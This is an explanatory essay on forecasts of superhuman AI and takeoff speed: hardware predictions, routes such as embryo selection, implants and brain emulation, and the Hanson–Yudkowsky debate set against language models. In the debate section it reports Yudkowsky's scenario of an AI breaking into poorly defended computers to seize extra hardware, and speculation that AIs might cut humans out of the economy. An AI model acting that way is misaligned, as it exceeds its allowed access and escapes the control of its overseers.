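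Moravec's speed forecasts have held up well. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from Apple desktop machines for roughly $5 million. It ran at about 10 trillion operations a second, seven years ahead of his 1988 schedule. A top graphics card of 2025, at about $2,000, performs around 100 trillion calculations a second, but only on work it can split into many parallel pieces, so these are not quite the instructions Moravec had in mind. Memory is much further behind. He expected a brain-like computer to need 100 million megabytes, and home computers typically have at most a few hundredths of one per cent of that as working memory.

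By the same standard, Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020, and he put that power at a hundred times Moravec's figure. The 2025 card delivers about a hundredth of the speed Kurzweil forecast at twice the price, although low-precision arithmetic, which AI programs can often use, narrows the gap considerably. The two forecasts fared differently mostly because the men estimated the brain's computing power differently, and nobody has settled whose estimate is closer.

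Hardware dates also turned out to be a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second in the mid-2000s, but human-level AI was still at least two decades away. Moravec and Vinge had both allowed for such a delay.

Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would match human abilities. He correctly expected them to master chess long before physical dexterity, and robots with a person's all-round manual skill are not yet common. But he expected social interaction to be among the last abilities machines would master, and chatbots already converse fluently on almost any subject.

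Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by then, but if somebody does so before 2030 with the methods of 2023, his defenders could say that the means existed on time. Whether any present system counts as human-level depends on the definition, so Vinge's later date of 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029 are both open to argument. Vinge's lower limit of 2005 was correct, but it ruled out only the most optimistic forecasts of 1993.

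These results don't yet show who was right about the speed of takeoff, because Good, Vinge and Kurzweil could all have been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive and right about what would follow it, or the reverse. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is due to be settled in 2029, and Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030.

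## Which technologies were expected to lead to superhuman intelligence?

Futurists have proposed several technologies that might lead to superhuman intelligence, and the speed of a takeoff depends partly on which one succeeds. Genetically enhanced children take about twenty years to grow up, whereas a finished computer program can be running in a thousand copies the next day if there are enough computers. Technologies that enhance the human body therefore suggest a soft (gradual) takeoff, while those that produce intelligent software allow a harder (more sudden) one.

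### Three lists

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. By "robotics" he mostly meant human-level AI, with or without a body, and he expected it to matter most. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes five routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a scanned brain on a computer), improvements to biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks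 and organisations.

| Route | Vinge | Kurzweil | Bostrom | Speed it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Listed first | The most important of his three revolutions | Plausibly the first to reach full superintelligence | Soft or hard |
| Whole brain emulation | Not listed | Expected, but after human-level AI | Feasible, though not soon | Slow to develop, possibly fast afterwards |
| Biological enhancement | Listed with little detail | Mainly a way to stay healthy | Could produce weak superintelligence | Soft |
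| Brain-computer interfaces | Part of an easier road than AI | The way for people to keep up with machines | Unlikely to produce superintelligence | Soft |
| Networks and organisations | Possibly the fastest | Not a separate route | Gradual gains | Soft, unless a network "wakes up" |

Having several possible routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. Bostrom agreed, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book. If five routes each had an even chance of working and were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 97 per cent. But a commenter on the guide objected that the routes are not independent. Vinge thought that AI, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would hold back all three.

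### Improving biological brains

Bostrom expected only modest gains from nutrition and education, and he doubted that any drug could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent. He expected more from embryo selection, in which a fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. He estimated that if scientists knew every common genetic variant that affects intelligence, choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points, the best of ten about 12, and the best of a hundred about 19.

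Repeated embryo selection could raise intelligence much more than a single round. Researchers would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos, and repeat the process. If each round took six months, ten generations would take five years. Bostrom thought the average person born this way might equal or slightly surpass the most intelligent human in history.

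Bostrom allowed five to ten years for gathering the genetic data, ten for parents to adopt the technique, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up and start work. That makes 35 to 45 years, so in 2014 he expected no significant effect before the middle of the century. Enhanced scientists could then speed up work on AI and brain emulation. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* includes this link in its diagram of the routes.

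Several American companies now sell embryo screening for predicted intelligence, but the predictions are far weaker than Bostrom assumed. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, roughly a fifth of Bostrom's figure. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but nobody has done this with humans.

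### Implants and nanobots

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for using computers to make people more capable, and he thought it was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. Human brains have already solved the hardest development problems, so building on them should be easier than first working out what they do and then building machines that can do it all. One of his proposals was to connect computers directly to the brain. He thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million, though it would need a vast number of precisely placed electrodes.

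Bostrom considered implants unlikely to produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and the eye can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. The brain's speed at making sense of information limits human thinking, and a faster connection doesn't increase that speed. An implant that did most of the interpreting itself would amount to human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

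*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, supports Bostrom's point. They estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much information reaches their senses.

Brain implants have improved a great deal as medical devices, but none has yet made a healthy person measurably more intelligent. When Bostrom wrote, paralysed patients could spell out a few words a minute by thought. In 2023, a Stanford team decoded one patient's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, a bit less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. By early 2026, Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded partly to help people keep up with AI, had given implants to about twenty people, who use them to control computers.

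#### Kurzweil's merger with the cloud

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers without surgery. He predicts that in the 2030s, robots no bigger than blood cells ("nanobots") will travel through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries. They will detect when nearby neurons fire, send the signals wirelessly to computers in the cloud, and stimulate neurons with the reply. The cloud would act as extra layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. Unlike the natural neocortex, these layers could keep growing because the skull wouldn't limit their size.

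Kurzweil expects most of a person's thinking to move gradually to the cloud as computers improve, so he doesn't expect a contest between humans and machines.

Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on nanotechnology, disputes the engineering ideas that Kurzweil takes from Eric Drexler. Drexler, an engineer, proposed building tiny machines from rigid gears, bearings and motors. In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), Jones argued that such designs would work poorly at the nanoscale, where water molecules constantly batter every part, surfaces stick together, and even stiff materials shake and bend. Living cells work at this scale because their soft molecules exploit the shaking and stickiness. Drexler's machines would need protection from stray molecules, which would surround any nanobot in the blood.

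Jones accepts that tiny machines are possible, since every living cell contains them. He expects useful ones to resemble biology and thinks they are much further off than Kurzweil does. A 2025 experiment fits his expectation fairly well. Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached tiny wireless devices to living immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used them to stimulate neurons. Kurzweil's nanobots would also have to read the activity of neurons across most of the neocortex.

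Kurzweil also writes about "three bridges", but these are stages in a plan for longer life, not superintelligence. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to use diet, exercise and supplements to survive until biotechnology could slow ageing. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until nanotechnology could repair their bodies molecule by molecule. Nanobots are part of both this plan and his plan for superintelligence.

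### Networks and human-machine teams

Vinge thought the internet was developing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification and might bring the singularity first. He gave the example of USENET, an early discussion network where system administrators helped one another solve problems. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down because of their complexity without it.

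Bostrom expected networks to improve more gradually. A group's intelligence depends on its members' abilities, how easily they can communicate, and how much effort they lose to things like status games and bureaucracy. Writing, printing and the internet all helped, but further gains are hard to find. *Superintelligence 6* notes that people put vast effort into improving organisations, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. But he thought it conceivable that the internet might one day lack only one ingredient for explosive growth, in which case the last step could be sudden.

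The economist Glen Weyl has argued that superintelligence already exists. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, he counted corporations, markets, democracies and religions as examples. If he is right, the takeoff began centuries ago and has been very soft. Organisations do many things that no individual can, but they don't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a corporation can't have a scientific insight that is beyond all of its employees.

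Vinge also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years the best teams could beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner added little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments in other fields by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams did outperform both when the human was the stronger partner. Human-machine teams may therefore be a route to superhuman intelligence only until machines overtake people.

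### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation turns a biological brain into software, so it could take a long time to develop and still have very rapid effects. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a plan for it after a workshop in Oxford with experts in neuroscience, microscopy and computing. They distinguish emulation from ordinary simulation because it reproduces the internal processes that cause a system's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

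To emulate a brain, engineers would need to know its parts, how they connect, and how each part responds to the others, but they wouldn't need to understand how intelligence works. If the copy were accurate enough, intelligence would emerge from it as it does from the original.

The first stage of whole brain emulation is scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. In the translation stage, software would line up the images, trace every nerve fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses and estimate their strength. In the final stage, simulation, a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body and environment.

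The scan would produce an enormous amount of data. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the consensus at the workshop was that scanners would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 800 trillion such blocks, and a human brain takes up about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At one byte per block, the total is about a billion terabytes:

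800 trillion bytes × 1.2 million ≈ 10²¹ bytes

#### How much detail does a copy need?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from its broad functions down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. Less detailed models need less computing power but more understanding, because the modeller has to know what to leave out. Most people at the workshop thought a model would need every neuron's connections and pattern of firing, and perhaps also the electrical state of its membranes and the concentrations of chemicals inside it.

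Whole brain emulation depends on "scale separation", which means that a model can ignore everything below a certain size and still behave correctly. Computers have this property, so an engineer can copy one by reproducing its ones and zeros but not its exact voltages. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

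*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions Jones's view that a brain emulation would have to include individual molecules, which would make it infeasible. He argues that engineers designed computers so that their logic doesn't depend on small physical details, but that there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to work the same way.

Nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals didn't spread as expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. This shows that a map of connections isn't enough to model the worm,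 though it falls well short of showing that a model needs every molecule.

Results from fruit flies are more encouraging. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a computer model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding, which suggests that some behaviour depends mostly on the wiring.

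Work on mammal brains is much further behind. In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about half a billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating worms and insects first, then mice, larger mammals and finally people. They also suggested training an animal before scanning it, to see whether the emulation remembered what the animal had learned. No emulation has yet passed that test.

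Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated that brain emulation has a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible. How suddenly it arrives depends on which technology is ready last. If scanning or computing power comes last, people will have some warning as they see emulations of larger and larger animals. If good models of neurons come last, scientists might already have a complete human scan and a fast enough computer, but no emulation would work until they fixed the final error. The first successful emulation could then be a human one.

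#### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicted that brain emulations, or "ems", would arrive within about a century, before any other kind of human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needed only faster computers, better scanners and adequate models of brain cells, which he thought would come sooner.

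Hanson then applied standard economics to workers whom employers could copy. Employers would make many copies of the most productive ems, so most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand people. Competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy might double every month or so. Hanson expected this era to last a year or two, during which a typical em would experience one or two thousand years. Humans who had investments would live off them.

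In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, Bostrom argued that research on brain emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation. When he and Vincent Müller asked specialists which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of the respondents from conferences on general AI included brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers did, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

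Hanson assumed in his forecast that AI would continue at its earlier pace, covering 5 or 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. AI has since advanced much faster than that, and brain emulation has still only reached worms and flies.

### Artificial intelligence, and how it actually developed

The Conversation article also describes three ways to build AI without copying a particular brain. Researchers could borrow a few principles from the brain, work from mathematics, or use brute force, where large amounts of computing power partly make up for a lack of insight.

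The most extreme brute-force approach would be to repeat evolution on a computer. Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so even the lower estimate was roughly a century away. But evolution mostly selects for traits other than intelligence, so a search aimed at intelligence could be more efficient. Bostrom couldn't say whether it would need a hundred thousand times less computing or 10²⁵ times less.

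A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to make the search more efficient. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that survive, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every connection in a network at once to reduce its errors. The commenter thought this might make the search ten billion times more efficient. Developers built today's leading AI systems by training very large neural networks with gradient descent.

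#### How far did the lists anticipate this?

All three lists included AI, but none included large neural networks trained on human writing as a separate route. Good's 1965 guess of a very large neural network was closer to today's language models. Vinge mentioned neural networks only in passing, as a field that would benefit from closer links with biology. Kurzweil expected detailed brain scans to reveal how to program intelligence, but language models learned mostly from text. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a model is closer to a simulation of human writing than to an emulation of a brain, because it learns to produce similar text without copying the processes in the writer's brain.

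Vinge correctly predicted that the internet would be important, but he thought it might become superhumanly intelligent itself. Instead, it gave AI developers the writing of billions of people to train their models on.

Of the three, Bostrom predicted the method most accurately, since he expected learning to be central and saw that hardware could partly replace insight. But he associated a sudden takeoff most closely with a "seed AI", a program that understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. He thought researchers might fail almost completely until they added one missing component, after which the program could improve itself rapidly. He even considered it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon write one on an ordinary personal computer.

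The abilities of today's AI systems are spread across billions or trillions of numbers that nobody knows how to rewrite by hand, and a major new model takes weeks or months to train on thousands of chips. AI already contributes to this process. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These systems could speed up AI research a great deal, but as long as each new generation needs a long training run, they can't redesign themselves in minutes as a seed AI might. Once developers have trained a better model, though, they can immediately run many copies of it.

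Another reason Bostrom expected a fast takeoff was that a human-level AI could read the whole internet and quickly become much more capable. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of it already, on the way to human level. The commenter was right, because language models learned from much of the internet's text while they were still far below human level at most tasks. Developers have therefore already obtained much of the gain that Bostrom expected to come suddenly.

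## Why did Yudkowsky expect a sudden takeoff, and why did Hanson disagree?

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

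Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. He used "FOOM" to mean that an AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon make technological advances that would take humans decades. He noticed that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the claim that the takeoff would be local, with one project racing ahead of the rest of the world, rather than global, with many projects and the whole economy rising together.

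### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's main argument starts with the history of life. Evolution improved animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution itself hardly changed. Human brains then produced science and technology at an accelerating rate, while the brains themselves stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would break this pattern, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one.

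He compared this to investing in a bond. Someone who spends the $10 in interest she receives every year has received $20 after two years and $30 after three. If she buys more bonds with the interest instead, those bonds earn interest too, and her money grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought an AI's feedback would be stronger than this, because human technology already grows roughly exponentially without anyone redesigning the human brain.

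Feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that stops. A programmer can run an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler might become 50 per cent faster once and then never improve again. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify some of its own rules for discovering rules. It improved noticeably for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode. A soft takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

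Several readers disputed this in the comments on Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*. One argued that if Yudkowsky couldn't make quantitative predictions, he couldn't say that a takeoff might last a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that estimating the size of a target is easier than predicting the path of whatever is flying towards it. Human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales, so he expected an AI's progress to be either much slower or much faster. Another reader pointed out that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's compound interest equation can take any value, so there is no sharp line between fast and slow.

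### Bostrom's formula, worked through

In Bostrom's formula, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement). We can use it to check how narrow Yudkowsky's "keyhole" for a gradual takeoff is. Suppose the AI now does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I.

If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is also proportional to intelligence:

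dI/dt = aI

This is exponential growth. If the constant a is about 0.69 per year, intelligence doubles every year and is 1,024 times its starting level after ten years.

Now suppose that improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter, so that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The equation becomes:

dI/dt = aI²

From the same starting rate, the first doubling takes a little under nine months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings add up to about 17 months, at which point the equation gives infinite intelligence, as in Solomonoff's argument about ever-faster computers.

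Recalcitrance could also rise if the easiest improvements come first, as Hanson argued in 1998. The table compares four cases in which intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Intelligence after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 3.3 | Infinite after 17 months |
| Stays constant | 2 | 1,024 |
| Rises with its square root | 1.8 | 20 |
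| Rises in direct proportion | 1.7 | 8 |

The last two rows suggest that gradual growth is possible under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky thought. An AI could become twenty times as intelligent in ten years, neither fizzling out nor exploding, without a finely tuned law of diminishing returns.

But the formula gives only the shape of the curve, and the choice of a year as the unit was arbitrary. If the AI does its research at the speed of a computer, the same curve could span a week. Yudkowsky's reply to his first critic still has some force, since the formula gives no reason to expect a timescale that suits humans. But the same critic also argued that humans do the early work of improving an AI, possibly for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a time on the human economy to build its parts.

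No agreed units exist for intelligence or recalcitrance, so these numbers are only illustrations. The formula is most useful for showing where Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree. Yudkowsky's argument depends on recalcitrance staying low well past the human level, and he looked to human evolution for evidence that it would.

### Chimpanzees and spare computers

According to Yudkowsky, humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Evolution, an undirected process, produced the difference in about five million years. He argued that if intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it approached the human level, humans should have needed something like a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes, but they did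 not.

He also suggested that there might be a threshold just below the human level, where a few final changes turn a fairly capable mind into an enormously capable one. In *Hard Takeoff* he called this only a light suggestion. Five million years is enough time for many complex changes. The decisive one may have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which programmers could give an AI much earlier. He accepted that the whole comparison might not apply to machines that humans design.

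Yudkowsky's dialogue "Surprised by Brains" uses the same history to warn against relying on precedent. Two observers who have watched evolution but never seen an intelligent creature argue about the first humans. The sceptic supposes that brains might invent things 50 per cent faster than natural selection does, and expects chimpanzees to keep up by trading ideas with humans, since the two species are 95 per cent the same. Both predictions sound sensible but turn out to be badly wrong. The dialogue shows that precedent can fail completely, though it can't show that precedent will fail for AI.

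Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because they had no way to copy the improvement. When early humans evolved better brains, the genes for them could spread only to their descendants. Groups of humans can also imitate and talk to one another, so a group that invents something useful gains less of a lead over its neighbours. For Hanson, the main question is whether AI projects will be more like two species or two groups of humans.

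Yudkowsky's other reason to expect a jump was a hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that an AI could suddenly use. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent many more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines. A successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

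Yudkowsky suspected that computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran about two billion steps a second. He guessed that someone who knew how could build a roughly human-level mind on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He admitted he had no real numbers behind this estimate.

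### Hanson's record of past growth

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and to keep them to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had everything UberTool would need, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's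 feedback loop had been too weak, because a mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't improve the engineer's brain.

Hanson based his forecast on the history of the world economy, which he describes as a sequence of growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time. In his estimates, output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after industry began. Growth became nearly 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If another jump of similar size happened today, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

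In 2008 Hanson estimated that the economy's next doubling time would be a week to a month, with a transition lasting a few years at most. In a later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he described a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little data for such a forecast. Hanson acknowledged some of the uncertainty, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern wouldn't continue.

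In his last long post of the 2008 exchange, Hanson wrote that history suggested watching for global growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. He called locality "the real sticking point". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes him sound much more cautious about speed than he was, because it presents him as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That description does fit how he thought inventions would accumulate.

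#### Can past growth predict the next jump?

Yudkowsky distrusted Hanson's extrapolation because he thought AI would change the cause of the trend, an argument he had already made about Moore's law. If engineers could think a million times faster, he expected technology to advance faster too, regardless of the past trend. He also objected that Hanson gave the same forecast whatever the next big innovation was. Yudkowsky could believe that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would lead to an economy that doubled every seven years, but he expected a superintelligence that redesigned itself to have a far larger effect.

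Hanson answered that economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth on many different cases, while Yudkowsky had invented his own theory and few others had tried it. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when an innovation changes the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. Hanson thought the historical record fitted this poorly. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

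Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into the theory. He was trying to explain how quickly good designs appear, and population or output might be a poor measure of that. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts better but eats more can leave the world with fewer wolves. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if past ones had no clear connection with past accelerations. This was one of his best points, because Yudkowsky had made his theory so loose that the historical record could neither contradict nor support it.

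### One insight or a mass of detail?

Yudkowsky and Hanson's argument about growth rested on different ideas of what intelligence is made of. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, its few most important design choices, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it contains. A small team might find the right design and pull far ahead if architecture matters most, but if content matters most, whoever has accumulated the most will usually lead, and others can copy that content piece by piece.

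Their test case was Cyc, a project in which Lenat's team had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since the 1980s. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this conclusion reasonable and praised the size of Cyc's collection.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed a test in which someone replaces every English word in a program with a meaningless label and then checks what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would know almost nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too. Someone who had every word replaced could no longer hold a conversation but would still know a great deal.

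Hanson asked how many brilliant insights a local takeoff would need. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he still considered that "nowhere near enough". In AI research, he saw endless variations on a few old designs. In a 2010 post included in his book with Yudkowsky, he compared minds to cities. Cities as valuable as New York work because people have got thousands of details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that suddenly outcompetes all the others.

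Yudkowsky agreed that insights might be hard to find, but he didn't think AI's slow progress showed that none existed. He gave the example of alchemists, who memorised long lists of recipes because they didn't know about atoms. Once chemists understood what they were doing, much of the difficulty disappeared.

### Could rival projects share their improvements?

A powerful insight would produce a local takeoff only if other projects couldn't obtain it. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and quality that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards and suppliers reduce the gap. He thought leaks had become much more common over time. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry spread far more evenly.

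Yudkowsky saw large barriers to trade between AIs. If two AIs with different designs each see an apple and form a concept of it, neither can directly use the other's concept. AI developers in 2008 could obtain shared data, such as records of chess games, but they couldn't buy learned understanding and add it to a new program. He expected self-improvements to be at least as hard to trade. He thought the takeoff would already have begun by the time AIs understood AI theory well enough to adapt one another's improvements.

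Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in incompatible varieties and then converge. The first cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol, but customers and suppliers eventually favoured one standard. Researchers who wrote papers had little reason to make their AI systems compatible, but companies selling products would have plenty. He thought an AI built from scratch by a loner would rarely beat one from a community that shared its improvements.

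Yudkowsky also argued that a global takeoff might not help humans much. Even if the AIs shared everything with one another, people couldn't install the improvements in their own brains, and would become like a country that can't adopt new technology. The AIs might then benefit from cutting slow and unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson thought this would be risky for the AIs, because they would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and killing humans might undermine those institutions.

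### What the language models have shown

Neither man predicted how developers would build the leading AI systems. Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks and replying that he was "emphatically not". Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come first. Large language models have since provided evidence for both sides.

The computing power used to train language models counts against Yudkowsky's guess about desktop computers. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. A good desktop from 2008 could do perhaps fifty billion calculations a second, so the same training would have taken it about 24 million years.

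But Yudkowsky was guessing what somebody who understood intelligence could achieve. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. A small model with eight billion adjustable numbers needs about 16 billion calculations to produce each word fragment. With enough memory, the 2008 desktop might have produced one or two fragments a second. Such models converse fluently, though they fall well short of human-level AI.

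Hanson was too pessimistic about simple designs. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers have come much closer to it that way than by coding facts by hand, as Cyc did, and Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's approach would not lead to general intelligence. Hanson's claim that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" has held up better, since language models learn from human writing. These models needed both a general architecture and an enormous amount of content, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either man.

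Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality. He had argued that an AI with humanlike skill in a field such as biology research would need a whole mind, and so could learn many other jobs. He compared an economy of narrow specialists to one that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Today a single language model can write code, summarise a contract and discuss biology.

The gradual development of language models was less favourable to Yudkowsky. He had listed several paths that his theory allowed, including one where programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI to average human ability, without the AI doing much to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. This fairly describes how companies developed language models, at least until AI began to do a significant part of the research.

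#### Has one project pulled ahead?

Improvements have spread between projects much as Hanson expected. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the following year.

Developers have even found a way to trade learned skills between different AIs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to help prepare about 800,000 training examples. It then trained smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on these examples, which made the models much better at mathematics. The AIs didn't need to share internal concepts, because one could learn from text another had written. In 2008 Yudkowsky had treated the lack of such trade as evidence that it would remain difficult.

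Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI held first place for most of the time between March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it, but other companies were often close behind. In 2025, Epoch estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. It had estimated a gap of about a year in 2024, but it used different methods, so the gap didn't necessarily shrink by nine months.

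By late 2026, no project had gained the kind of lead that Yudkowsky described. Public rankings may understate the gaps between companies, though, because companies use new models internally before they release them. A few very rich companies also do most of the frontier work, and cheap copies of their models can spread widely without giving anyone else the means to train the next frontier model.

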